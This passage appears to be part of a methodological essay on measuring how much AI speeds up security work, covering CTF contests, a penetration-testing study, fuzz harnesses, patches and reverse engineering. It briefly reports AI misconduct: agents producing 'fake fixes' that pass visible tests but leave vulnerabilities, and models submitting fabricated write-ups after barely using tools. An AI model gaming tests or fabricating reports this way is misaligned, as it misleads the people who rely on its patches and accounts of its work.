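AI and human teams in the same competition get the same tasks and the same clock. In November 2025, Hack The Box held a 72-hour contest called NeuroGrid with 36 challenges. Of the teams that attempted at least one challenge, 958 were human-only and 120 were AI teams, in which people supervised agents. According to Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* of March 2026, the AI teams were 1.4 times faster overall, a time saving of 30%. Among the top 5% of teams, the AI teams were 4.1 times faster, a saving of 76%.

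These figures compare the median solve times of the teams that solved each challenge. A median describes an ordinary successful team, so it avoids the main problem with first solve times. But it leaves out every team that failed, and AI teams failed less often, with an average solve rate of 27% against 16% for human-only teams.

Counting only successes can understate the AI's speedup. Suppose ten human teams and ten AI teams try a challenge. Two human teams solve it, in 4 and 6 hours, and five AI teams solve it, in 2, 3, 6, 8 and 10 hours. The AI teams appear slower because their median is 6 hours and the human median is 5. But the fastest AI team beat the fastest human team by 2 hours, the second-fastest AI team beat the second-fastest human team by 3, and three more AI teams than human teams solved the challenge.

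Other features of NeuroGrid could make it too high. Teams chose whether to compete with AI, so the best AI teams may have included unusually strong hackers. If Hack The Box ranked the two groups separately, the top 5% of AI teams was only about six teams. The overall figure is also uncertain, because Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes the AI teams as marginally slower on average. Both could be right if one uses medians and the other means, but Hack The Box did not publish the means needed to check.

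Anthropic entered its model Claude in seven competitions in 2025. That March, in a Hack The Box contest between AI and human teams, Claude solved 19 of 20 challenges and kept pace with the fastest human team for about the first 17 minutes. Several copies of Claude ran at once, each on a different challenge.

Human teams also divide up the work, so this is a fair comparison of elapsed time, but it doesn't show how one copy of Claude compares with one analyst. Suppose six copies solve six challenges in 10 minutes, while a team of three people needs 20 minutes for the same six, a 2× speedup in elapsed time. The people spent 60 minutes of working time and the copies spent 60 minutes of machine time. Both averaged 10 minutes per challenge, so one copy was no faster than one person. A company that needs answers quickly will still care about the 2× speedup, especially since extra copies are easier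 to get than extra analysts.

Claude's ranking also depended on when the clock started. A researcher launched Claude 32 minutes late, and it finished 30th of 161 teams. Anthropic calculated that it would have come 22nd if it had started on time. That is a reasonable estimate of Claude's speed, but a fair comparison would make the same correction for any human teams that started late.

In an Airbnb competition in June 2025, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place. It solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th. A speedup calculated after one hour would have left out the harder challenges, on which Claude got stuck. In two of the hardest competitions, PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier, Claude solved nothing, so there was no speedup to calculate. Models improved quickly after that, and Peters notes that by November 2025 Anthropic's Claude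 Opus 4.5 was solving about 82% of a subset of Cybench at the first attempt.

### Timed experts and the 60× to 245× claim

Timing people while they do the task avoids counting the idle days that inflate some first solve times. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had five language models draw attack graphs (diagrams of the steps by which an attacker can move through a system) from the logs of five hacking exercises. They compared these with graphs by hired security professionals. The professionals took 30, 30, 45, 45 and 90 minutes, and the models took between 9 and 56 seconds.

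The published speedup of 60× to 245× is the range of the 25 ratios, one for each model on each exercise. The human times total four hours, and a model took 2 minutes 7 seconds on average for all five graphs, so the overall speedup is 114×.

All five human times are multiples of 15 minutes, so they are probably rounded. If "30 minutes" means anything from 22.5 to 37.5, the 60× could be between 45× and 75×. The professionals' graphs were also the standard for judging the models, and people tend to take more care over a reference answer than over a working document, which would make the human time longer than in ordinary work. Even so, this claim has a much better basis than the 3,600×, because the professionals were working during the time counted and the range shows the low end as well as the high one.

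When a task has several timings, the choice of average matters too. If two experts take 2 and 8 hours, the ordinary average is 5 hours. The geometric mean is the square root of 2 × 8, or 4 hours, which is lower because it gives less weight to very long times. METR uses geometric means, and ordinary averages would make its human times about 25% longer. The ordinary average is better for estimating how many hours a team will save, because the team's total includes the slow cases.

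### Professionals on the same target

The most direct comparison gives people and AI the same system to attack. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) did this in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, using a university network of about 8,000 computers and other devices. A penetration test is an authorized attack that looks for weaknesses so that the owner can fix them. The researchers paid ten professionals a flat fee of $2,000 each and asked them to work for at least ten hours. They ran their own agent system, ARTEMIS, for 16 hours but counted only the first ten.

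Each valid finding earned points for its severity and technical difficulty. Lin and colleagues tested ARTEMIS in two versions, one that combined several companies' models and one that used only GPT-5:

| Participant | Valid findings | Score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 111.4 | $60 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 | 95.2 | $59 |
| Average of the ten professionals | 6.9 | 61.2 | $60 |
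| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 53.2 | $18 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 25.4 | $60 |

The human cost is the average salary of a US penetration tester, about $125,000 a year. The abstract mentions ARTEMIS's second place and a cost of $18 an hour, but these belong to different versions. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a salaried tester, and the $18 version came seventh. The professionals were actually paid $2,000, which is 3.4 times the $590 cost of running the second-place version for ten hours. The size of the saving therefore depends on whether the alternative is an employee or a contractor.

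This design fixes the time and compares the results, so it doesn't measure speedup directly, but the ratios of scores give a rough guide. In the same ten hours, the better version of ARTEMIS scored 1.6 times as many points as the average professional, 0.85 times as many as the best, and 3.7 times as many as the lowest-scoring. These ratios are all in the single digits or below, even though ARTEMIS had up to eight agents working in parallel. They would equal speedups only if points accumulated at a steady rate, which is unlikely because easy weaknesses tend to be found first.

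The human hours are less exact than they look. The top scorer had studied the network from outside before receiving the machine set up for the test. The professionals' active time, estimated from their typing, varied widely and didn't correlate with success, partly because some started a scan and came back later for the results.

The conditions also differed from a normal job. Most penetration tests last one to two weeks, and more time might have helped the best professionals, who were more likely than ARTEMIS to build on a weakness they had found. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. Lin and colleagues had too few participants to test the differences statistically.

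A baseline like this is expensive, with the professionals' fees alone coming to $20,000. The university also fixed the weaknesses before publication, so later AI systems can't be given the same test. Newer models would probably do much better than the ones in this study, but measuring the improvement would require new professionals and a new network, or a preserved copy of the old one.

### Historical projects

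Sometimes the only available figure for human time comes from a famous project. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, has traditionally taken experts years. The usual comparison is seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify.

Suppose an AI system proves security properties of 100 small libraries. Counting each proof as 20 person-years, the time it took to verify seL4, would give a total of 2,000 person-years, which is probably far too high. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel's code does what its full specification requires. The proofs for the libraries might cover something much narrower, for example that a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. An expert could prove that in far less time, and today's proof tools are also better than those of the 2000s.

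The seL4 figure is good evidence that verification used to take too much work for most software. To calculate a speedup, someone would have to time experts using current tools to prove the same properties for a sample of the same libraries. Timing them on even five libraries would give a better baseline than the seL4 figure.

### Which human?

The human time should come from whoever would otherwise do the work. If a company gives crash triage to junior analysts, it would save their hours and wages. The ten professionals in the ARTEMIS study had all passed a selection process, yet the best scored 4.4 times as many points as the lowest, so choosing a different person as the baseline can change a speedup more than fourfold. METR's researcher similarly notes that its baselines come from skilled professionals and that top engineers at AI companies would be faster.

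Familiarity with the code matters as much as general skill. METR uses self-contained tasks that need little background knowledge, but much real security work happens in code that somebody on the team knows well. Suppose a maintainer can fix a bug in one hour, a newcomer needs five hours of reading before doing the same one-hour fix, and an agent takes 30 minutes. The speedup is 2× compared with the maintainer and 12× compared with the newcomer. But the newcomer has to do most of that reading only once. If none of it is repeated, ten fixes in the same project take the newcomer 15 hours, or 1.5 hours per fix, and the speedup falls to 3×. A study that gives each participant a single task in an unfamiliar project would measure the 12× speedup.

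Incentives affect human times too. Competitors race for points and can stop as soon as they have the flag, without writing a report. Someone paid by the hour has no financial reason to hurry, and someone on a flat fee may stop early. Researchers should pay participants for both correct results and speed, and publish the terms.

Then there are the people who fail. Suppose three analysts try a task. One finishes in 3 hours, one in 5, and one gives up after 8. If an agent takes an hour, there are at least three defensible speedups:

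| Treatment of the failed attempt | Human time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 4 hours | 4× |
| Count it as if it had finished at 8 hours | 5 hours 20 minutes | 5.3× |
| Divide all hours worked by the number of successes | 8 hours | 8× |

The middle figure is a lower limit, since the third analyst would have needed more than 8 hours. METR excludes failed attempts because its participants often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, but it acknowledges that including them would lengthen its human times. Excluding a failure makes sense if a participant's computer broke down, but not if the task was too hard. The 8-hour figure is the most useful for planning, because an employer pays for failed attempts too. A study should apply the same rule to the AI's failures as to the humans'.

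### Which tools may the human use?

Security analysts rarely work without automation. All ten professionals in the ARTEMIS study began by scanning the network with standard tools, then checked the results by hand. An analyst in 2026 probably also has an AI assistant. A study can compare a new AI system with an analyst who works unaided, uses conventional automation, or already uses AI.

Suppose writing a harness takes an analyst 10 hours with only an editor and a compiler, 5 hours with templates and code search, and 2 hours with those tools plus an AI assistant. A new agent takes 30 minutes, including human checking.

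| Human baseline | Human time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided analyst | 10 hours | 20× |
| Analyst with conventional automation | 5 hours | 10× |
| Analyst who already uses AI | 2 hours | 4× |

The unaided analyst, who has only an editor and a compiler, is a baseline that stays the same while tools change every year, so researchers can use it to compare systems from 2023 and 2026. It is also the easiest condition to describe and reproduce. Its drawback is that using it attributes to AI savings that come from templates and search. In the example, conventional tools alone provide a 2× speedup, which a team that already has them can't gain again.

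Analysts using conventional automation are the better baseline for judging what AI adds, because both sides of the comparison then have the tools a competent team could have built without AI. This baseline is harder to define, since one team may have years of scripts and another almost none. A researcher can also make the AI look good by giving the analysts weak tools. Naming the tools and letting experienced analysts bring their own would reduce that risk.

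For a team deciding whether to buy a new system, the relevant comparison is an analyst who already uses AI. In the example, the purchase saves 1.5 hours per harness, not the 9.5 implied by the 20× figure. But this baseline changes quickly. If assistants improve and the analyst's time falls from 2 hours to 1, the new agent's speedup drops from 4× to 2×, even though the agent is as fast as before. This makes results from different months hard to compare unless each study names the assistant and its version.

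Keeping AI out of the human side is also becoming difficult. Hack The Box does not describe any check that NeuroGrid's human-only teams avoided chatbots, and some may well have used one. If they did, the measured speedup would be smaller than the real difference between working with and without AI. Randomly assigning analysts to work with or without AI evens out differences in skill, but researchers still have to decide which tools the group without AI may use and enforce that rule.

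For most claims that AI saves security analysts time, conventional automation is the best main baseline, because it separates the effect of AI from that of ordinary tools and doesn't change every few months. Where possible, a study should also time analysts who use a current AI assistant. The speedups multiply. In the example, the assistant gives a 2.5× speedup over conventional tools and the agent gives 4× over the assistant, so the agent gives 10× over conventional tools. A team that already has the assistant would gain only the 4×.

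## Did both sides deliver the same result?

Even an accurate human time gives a misleading speedup if the analyst finished the task and the AI system didn't. Suppose a fuzzing harness is judged by the share of the target function's branches that it reaches. An analyst's harness reaches 60% of them after 2 hours of work and 90% after 10 hours. An agent spends 30 minutes and produces one that reaches 60%. Dividing the analyst's 10 hours by the agent's 30 minutes gives a speedup of 20×, but the analyst spent 8 of those hours on branches that the agent's harness never reached. The analyst's harness reached 60% after 2 hours, so the speedup at equal quality is 4×.

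Researchers can match quality by setting a standard and timing how long each side takes to meet it. They can also fix the time and compare the results, as Lin and colleagues did when they counted ten hours each for ARTEMIS and the professionals. Either way, the human results have to pass the same check as the AI's, because people make mistakes too. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 study of 4,080 security fixes, about 7% of which did not fully remove the vulnerability. A comparison that assumes human patches are perfect would hold the AI to a standard that people don't meet.

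### Ranked lists of functions

The best way to compare two rankings is to count the vulnerable functions near the top of each, as CERT Polska does, with the cut-off set at the number of functions the team can afford to test. For this, researchers need a program with known vulnerabilities, such as an old version whose later fixes show which functions were at fault. The analyst and the AI system each rank the functions without seeing the fixes. Here is an invented result for a library with 500 functions, eight of them vulnerable:

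| Functions the team can test | Vulnerable ones on the analyst's list | Vulnerable ones on the AI's list |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 20 | 5 | 3 |
| 40 | 6 | 5 |

Both lists are far better than chance, since 20 functions picked at random would include 0.3 vulnerable ones on average. But it takes 40 functions from the AI's list to cover as many vulnerable ones as 20 from the analyst's. If the analyst took 40 hours and the AI took one, the speedup appears to be 40×. Testing the 20 extra functions at an hour of working time each brings the AI's total to 21 hours and reduces the speedup to 1.9×.

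The penalty depends on how much working time each harness takes. If an agent writes the extra 20 harnesses in almost no working time, the speedup goes most of the way back to 40×. A precise list therefore matters less to a team with a good harness generator. Yang and colleagues, for example, were able to have HarnessAgent attempt up to 300 functions per library.

Known vulnerabilities have two drawbacks as test material. The model's training data may include descriptions of them, which the analyst presumably hasn't memorized. Also, a list that predicts already-found vulnerabilities well may be worse at predicting the ones nobody has found yet. Using vulnerabilities that became public after the model's training ended solves the first problem but not the second.

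Much of Orion's score for interface identification comes from agreement on code metrics, which is a much weaker test. *Thinking More, Harnessing Better* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that choosing functions requires following the data that passes between them. In its example, j40, a C library for JPEG XL images, decoding takes seven functions, which load the file, set the output format, step through the frames, extract the pixels and free the memory. A harness can't reach a bug in the pixel code unless it calls the earlier functions first. A list that names only the pixel function correctly identifies the dangerous code, but whoever writes the harness still has to work out which other functions to call.

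### Fuzz harnesses

Harness quality can be tested at several levels, and each level catches faults that the previous one misses:

| Test | Faults it catches | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The harness compiles | Wrong names, types or header files | Invented stand-ins for real functions |
| Fuzzing reaches the target function | Set-up that stops too early | Calls that ignore the fuzzer's data |
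| Coverage rises inside the target | Calls that always do the same thing | Misuse of the library that causes false crashes |
| Fuzzing triggers a known bug | Wrong set-up for that bug | Faults that affect only other bugs |
| Fuzzing finds new bugs, with few false crashes | Most remaining faults | Little, but the result depends on how many bugs are left |

Checking results only at a low level can distort a speedup considerably. When Yang and colleagues gave the model DeepSeek V3.2 very little information about the code, 61 of its harnesses passed the usual checks, but 24 of those contained invented stand-ins. Dividing the total time by 61 instead of 37 would make the time per harness 39% too low.

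A harness that reaches its target also may not fuzz it usefully. In an hour of fuzzing, 75% of HarnessAgent's harnesses raised coverage inside the target function, while 12.5% never reached it. Harnesses that call more functions can even cover less code. On the networking library c-ares, Zhang and colleagues found that PromeFuzz's harnesses called 112 functions and covered 3,848 branches, while those from their own tool, SynapseFlow, called 66 functions and covered 4,299 branches. Many harnesses from the older tools called functions without passing them the fuzzer's data, so the same code ran every time.

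#### Coverage against existing harnesses

An existing harness is a convenient standard for judging a new one. In *Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) tested a group of agents on seven methods (the Java term for functions) from six popular Java libraries. OSS-Fuzz already had harnesses for all seven. They measured method-targeted coverage, which counts only code that runs while the target method is running. Ordinary coverage would also count unrelated code that the harness runs during set-up.

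On this measure, the agents' harnesses had a median gain of 26% over the OSS-Fuzz harnesses, but across the whole package the median gain was only 6%. The smaller figure matters because the two sets of harnesses had different goals. The agents targeted a single method and used coverage reports to improve their harnesses, while the OSS-Fuzz harnesses sometimes tested more than that method. For the JSON library Jackson, the OSS-Fuzz harness also called other functions after the target method and covered more of the package than the agents' harness did.

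The measure also revealed a serious fault in the OSS-Fuzz harness for the parser generator ANTLR4. The harness calls one method to build a grammar from the fuzzer's data and a second to create a parser from that grammar. The first method kept failing, so the harness had 0% coverage of the second for the whole run. The agents wrote a separate harness for each method and reached both. A comparison that treated the OSS-Fuzz harness as adequate human work would have required no coverage of the second method.

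These results don't establish a speedup. The agents took about ten minutes per harness, but nobody recorded how long the OSS-Fuzz harnesses took to write, or whether their writers stopped because they had run out of ideas or because the harness was good enough. The existing harnesses therefore provide a baseline only for quality. To compare both time and quality, researchers would have to time Java developers writing new harnesses for the same seven methods and then fuzz every harness for equally long.

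#### Real bugs and false crashes

The purpose of a harness is to find bugs, and a harness that misuses the library produces crashes that waste people's time. Yang and colleagues ran HarnessAgent on 11 libraries, fuzzed each harness for an hour and sorted the crashes by hand:

| Library | Harnesses | Real bugs | False crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| c-ares | 103 | 1 | 1 |
| cJSON | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| exiv2 | 143 | 3 | 3 |
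| lcms | 231 | 2 | 4 |
| libaom | 218 | 0 | 1 |
| libjpeg-turbo | 166 | 1 | 3 |
| liblouis | 130 | 4 | 1 |
| libpcap | 73 | 0 | 9 |
| libssh | 283 | 3 | 6 |
| libtiff | 229 | 1 | 11 |
| libvpx | 243 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 1,854 | 15 | 43 |

Only 26% of the crashes were real bugs, and the share varied from four in five for liblouis to none in nine for libpcap. The false crashes came mainly from harnesses that called internal functions before the library was ready, freed memory that the library still owned, or passed arguments that no real caller would pass. The agents of Loose and colleagues wrote harnesses that caused 14 crashes in a 12-hour campaign, all of them genuine and traced to three separate bugs. The two results don't show which system is better, because these harnesses were in Java, which manages memory automatically and so rules out many of the mistakes that a C harness can make.

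Counting new bugs is an imperfect test of quality because nobody knows how many there were to find. An excellent harness for a library without bugs finds nothing. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing 25 known bugs and having four tools write ten harnesses for each, all of which compiled. In 24 hours of fuzzing, 83% of SynapseFlow's harnesses triggered the bug, compared with 47% for OSS-Fuzz-Gen. If both tools took 10 minutes per compiled harness, they would look equally fast, but SynapseFlow would take 12 minutes per harness that triggered the bug and OSS-Fuzz-Gen would take 21.

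The results also depend on what counts as a real bug. In a separate search for new bugs, 31 of SynapseFlow's 40 distinct crashes (77.5%) were genuine, compared with one of OSS-Fuzz-Gen's 47. But 24 of those 31 were in functions that the libraries' developers had marked as deprecated or unsafe, which a human analyst might have deliberately skipped. If those 24 aren't counted as genuine, SynapseFlow's share falls to seven of 40, or 17.5%. All the tools in this comparison ran on Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, and would probably make fewer mistakes with a current one.

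### Patches

Suppose a program copies a user's name into a block of memory with room for 64 characters, and a fuzzer crashes it with a 100-character name. A patch that rejects names of exactly 100 characters compiles, stops that crash and passes all the existing tests, which use short names. But it is a fake fix, meaning a patch that passes the visible tests and leaves the vulnerability in place, because an attacker can still send 101 characters. A correct patch checks that the name fits in the block.

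A hidden test is one that the writer of the patch cannot see. Here, the hidden tests might use names of 65, 101 and 5,000 characters, all of which would overflow the block, and a name of 64 characters, which the program should still accept. The fake fix fails on the 65-character name. The 64-character name catches a patch that removes the vulnerability by rejecting ordinary names.

A patch must stop the crash and pass the visible tests, but as the example shows, that isn't enough. The crashing input is only one of many that reach the same flaw, and the tests cover only the behavior that somebody thought to check. This matters especially for an agent that keeps revising its patch until the tests pass, since it will stop there whether or not it has fixed the flaw. Human developers under time pressure can make the same mistake, so their patches should be run against the hidden tests too.

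Hidden tests can also be wrong. Researchers often take them from the change that originally fixed the problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that such tests can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular solution. For example, a test might require a specific error message and reject a sound patch that words the message differently. A person who knows the code still has to judge the doubtful cases.

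#### What maintainers accept

When maintainers decide whether to merge a patch (add it to the project), they consider more than tests can check. Lbath and colleagues collected some of the few published figures for AI patches. Maintainers merged every patch submitted from PortGPT, an agent that adapts existing Linux kernel fixes to older versions. They merged 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet, a program run by the security company Trail of Bits. OpenAI's Defense Factory, which patches software for selected partners, had to withdraw 0.53% of its fixes.

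These rates measure different things. PortGPT starts from a fix that is already known to be correct, which makes its task easier than writing a new one. People reviewed the patches in the first two programs, so those rates describe the agent and its reviewers together. The withdrawal rate includes only faults that somebody noticed after the fix went in. A fix that breaks the software attracts complaints quickly, but one that leaves the vulnerability in place can go unnoticed for years by everyone except an attacker.

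METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a more controlled test. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, with automated tests that check solutions. METR had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 AI patches without telling them who or what had written each one. The patches fixed ordinary bugs and added small features, so the study is only indirect evidence about security patches.

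The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. This gives a useful baseline for judging the AI patches. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the model does half as well as the humans (34 ÷ 68 = 50%), whereas comparing it with a perfect score would suggest that two-thirds of its patches are bad. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the automated tests were not good enough to merge. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

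An agent that appears 40 times faster per test-passing patch would therefore be about 20 times faster per patch of mergeable quality, before counting the time spent on rejected patches. METR advises against reading the result as a limit on what AI can do. Each agent had only one attempt and, unlike a human developer, no chance to respond to a reviewer. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now over a year old. METR suggests a follow-up comparing how long people and agents take to produce a finished patch, including revisions, which is the measurement needed to calculate a speedup for patching.

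### A well-matched comparison

The best example of matched quality comes from reverse engineering, working out what a compiled program does without its source code. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI models two programs that 48 people had analyzed in an earlier study. RPC answers commands over its own encrypted protocol, and Secrets manages encrypted files. Both sides used IDA Pro, a standard tool for reading compiled programs, and neither could run the programs.

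Each program has a rubric of seven yes-or-no questions about what the analyst understood, so every write-up gets a score from 0 to 7. Each model analyzed each program five times. The researchers compared the models with the ten people who earned the most points per minute on each program. These ten set a high standard, averaging 6.7 points on RPC, while the 28 people in the middle averaged 4.2.

#### The non-inferiority test

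An ordinary significance test would not show that the scores are equal. If a model averaged 5.0 points on RPC over five runs, with a standard deviation of 2.0, it would be 1.7 points behind the ten people. The test would find no significant difference, but only because five runs with that much spread are too few to tell whether the scores really differ.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof the other way round. It asks whether the data rule out the possibility that one side is worse by more than a margin fixed beforehand. The figures for GPT-5.5 Pro on RPC show how it works:

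1. Choose the margin. Doria and colleagues used one point, since even strong analysts sometimes miss an item.
2. Subtract the human average from the model's. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 6.8 and the people 6.7, a difference of +0.1.
3. Calculate the uncertainty of that difference. The standard deviations were 0.4 over five runs and 0.5 over ten people, so the standard error is √(0.4²/5 + 0.5²/10), or about 0.24.
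4. Find the lowest plausible difference. With samples of this size, the 95% lower limit is about 1.8 standard errors below the measured difference, and 0.1 − 1.8 × 0.24 is about −0.33.
5. Compare the limit with the margin. Since −0.33 is above −1, the data rule out a deficit of more than one point, and GPT-5.5 Pro passes.

With nine models and two programs, there were 18 tests, enough that a model could pass one by luck. The researchers therefore required stronger evidence from each test.

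The group of three leading commercial models narrowly passed on Secrets but failed on RPC. It was 0.43 points behind the people on Secrets, with a lower limit of −0.92, and 1.5 points behind on RPC, with a lower limit of −2.21. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the oldest of the three, was the weakest.

| | RPC | Secrets | Passed on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten top-ranked people | 6.7 | 5.5 | |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 | |
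| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 | No |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 | No |
| Three smaller or older models | 0.0 to 0.2 | 2.0 to 2.4 | No |

#### The times

Doria and colleagues calculated the speedup only for the three models that passed on both programs:

| Program | Ten top-ranked people | Three models | Speedup | Time saving |
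|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPC | 75.0 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 7.2× | 86% |
| Secrets | 46.6 minutes | 11.1 minutes | 4.2× | 76% |

The comparison had to leave out the other models. In 17 runs, a model scored zero, and in 12 of these it barely used the tools before submitting a fabricated write-up. Giving up early takes little time, so comparing times alone would have made those runs look good.

As in the CAI study, this comparison is between fast people and the best-performing AI. Selecting fast people lowers the measured speedup, while selecting the best AI raises it. However, a team using AI would also choose the best models.

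The scores have some error. GPT-5.1 marked the write-ups and agreed with human judges on 94.5% of the 200 marks checked. At that rate, a seven-item score contains 0.4 wrong marks on average, which is not negligible next to a one-point margin, although errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The rubric also weights every item equally. If six items describe how a program works and the seventh is the vulnerability, an analysis that is one point short may have missed the only thing the client wanted to know. A study for such a client should make the vulnerability item compulsory.

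The study's main limit is that it covers two compact programs. Of the 48 people, 39 agreed that the tasks were representative of real software, but the models' way of working may suit small programs especially well. The three successful models mostly jumped around the program reading new functions and seldom returned to one they had read. This works as long as everything they have read fits into the amount of text a model can handle at once. Doria and colleagues checked 4,000 real programs and found that the full code of 1.9% of Linux system programs and 39.1% of Windows applications was too long even for models that can handle a million tokens (word fragments). The source code of the two challenges was also public, so the models may have seen it during training, although the rubric and the human write-ups were not public.

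#### Using the test for other tasks

The same test would work for harnesses or patches, but it needs a lot of human work when each result is either a success or a failure. Suppose 80% of the harnesses from each side, human and agent, trigger a known bug. To have an 80% chance of showing that the agent is no more than 10 percentage points worse, a study needs about 200 harnesses from each side. If a person takes six hours to write each one, the human harnesses would take 1,200 hours. Widening the margin to 20 points reduces this to about 50 harnesses from each side and 300 hours of human work, but then an agent could pass with a true success rate of 65%.

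Scores with several levels, like the seven-point rubric, need fewer attempts because each attempt gives more information. A harness could earn points for compiling, reaching the target, raising coverage and triggering the bug. The easy points can hide a failure to trigger the bug, which matters most, so a study should also report the share of harnesses that triggered it.

### Fast drafts

Requiring equal quality may understate how useful AI is. A developer who gets a half-working harness in ten minutes can start editing it instead of reading documentation, but a strict comparison counts no time saved if the harness never meets the standard. During an attack, when speed can matter more than completeness, a team may prefer a mostly correct account of a malicious program in ten minutes to a full one in 75 minutes.

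This is a good reason to report speed and quality together instead of dropping the quality requirement. Given "10 minutes and 5 points out of 7, compared with 75 minutes and 6.7 points", the incident team has the information it needs, and a team that needs a complete analysis can see that the faster one scored lower. Several pairs are better, because they show how much results improve with extra time. HarnessAgent produced working harnesses for 72% of the C functions on its first attempt, 78% by the second and 88% by the third. A similar series for human analysts would let readers compare the two sides at whatever level of quality they need.

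The time and quality score have to come from the same runs, which Orion's did not. Even then, they don't always settle which side did better. The choice is easy if the AI is faster and at least as good, as the three successful models were in the reverse engineering study. If it is faster but worse, the answer depends on how much the lower quality matters to the team.

Paired comparisons work better for harnesses and analyses than for patches. An incomplete harness may still find something, and people can improve it. A fake fix is worse than no patch, because the team closes the report and stops looking while the vulnerability is still there. Only patches that pass the hidden tests and a maintainer's review should count towards a speedup.

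## How should checking, rework, set-up and failed runs be counted?

Orion's patching agent took 80 seconds over a task that takes a person an hour, a speedup of 45× before anyone has reviewed the patch. The review times in this table are assumptions, since NVIDIA's researchers did not report any:

| Human review | Total time with AI | Speedup | Time saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 minute 20 seconds | 45× | 98% |
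| 5 minutes | 6 minutes 20 seconds | 9.5× | 89% |
| 15 minutes | 16 minutes 20 seconds | 3.7× | 73% |
| 30 minutes | 31 minutes 20 seconds | 1.9× | 48% |

The totals are elapsed time if the reviewer starts immediately. Working time leaves out Orion's 80 seconds, and by that measure the three reviews give speedups of 12×, 4× and 2×. Halving a 15-minute review would save 7.5 minutes, more than five times the length of Orion's entire run.

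Human patches normally get a review too. If NVIDIA's one-hour figure covers only writing the patch, and a colleague then spends 15 minutes reviewing each human or AI patch, the human patch takes 75 minutes and the AI patch takes 16 minutes 20 seconds, a 4.6× speedup.

### The expected time of a task

Some reviews end with a rejection, and then a person has to do the work after all. Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026), in *From Hype to ROI*, give a formula for the average time per task when this happens. It has three inputs:

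- Accuracy, E, is the probability that the AI's answer is correct.
- The speed ratio, η (eta), is the time a person spends when the answer is correct, as a share of the time the task takes by hand. It includes prompting the model and checking its output.
- The rework penalty, β (beta), is the extra time that a wrong answer costs on top of redoing the whole task by hand, again as a share of the manual time.

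A correct answer takes η of the manual time, and this happens in a share E of cases. A wrong answer takes 1 + β, and this happens in the other 1 − E. The average is therefore:

time with AI ÷ manual time = E × η + (1 − E) × (1 + β)

The speedup is 1 divided by the formula's result. With E = 0.9, η = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the formula gives 0.09 + 0.11 = 0.20, so the speedup is 5×. At these values, ten tasks that each take an hour by hand take two hours in total with AI. Nine succeed in 6 minutes each, and the tenth fails and takes 66 minutes. Someone who timed only the nine successes would report a 10× speedup, even though the failure took more than half of the total time.

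A faster model can't remove that failure. If correct answers took no time at all, the ten tasks would still take 66 minutes, and the speedup would be 9.1×. This ceiling depends on accuracy:

| Accuracy | Speedup with η = 0.1 and β = 0.1 | Ceiling as η approaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7× | 1.8× |
| 80% | 3.3× | 4.5× |
| 90% | 5× | 9.1× |
| 95% | 6.7× | 18× |
| 99% | 9.1× | 91× |

The three-digit speedups in this field therefore depend on extremely high accuracy. For Orion's 204× speedup on harnesses to hold for working time, at least 99.5% of the harnesses would have to be right, even with no rework penalty. Only 42% to 68% of them met all eight quality criteria. If a person had to rewrite the rest from scratch, the speedup could not exceed 3.1×.

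Wrong answers often don't need a complete rewrite, though, and in those cases the formula underestimates the speedup. For example, someone can add a missing set-up step to a harness without starting again. If repairs take 30% of the manual time, each wrong answer in the 5× example takes 0.3 + 0.1 of the manual time instead of 1 + 0.1, and the speedup rises to 7.7×. Studies that use the formula should record how long repairs take, because this matters about as much as the number of repairs.

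### When AI costs time

The rework penalty depends on when an error comes to light. If a wrong answer is obvious at a glance, β is close to zero, and even an inaccurate tool saves some time. If the error surfaces only at the end of the assisted attempt, the person has wasted that whole attempt, so β equals η. The formula then simplifies:

E × η + (1 − E) × (1 + η) = 1 + η − E

AI saves time when this is less than 1, which happens only when E is greater than η. A tool that saves 30% of the time when it is right has a speed ratio of 0.7, so it must be right more than 70% of the time. At 80% accuracy it saves 10% overall, and at 60% it makes the work 10% longer. A tool with a speed ratio of 0.1 needs only 10% accuracy to break even, so a very fast tool can be wrong often and still save time.

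Some errors are found even later. A harness can pass review and run for a day before the analyst, having spent an hour reading useless coverage reports, finds that it never reached its target. In general, AI saves time when E is greater than β ÷ (1 − η + β). With η = 0.7 and β = 1.5, the tool needs to be right more than 83% of the time.

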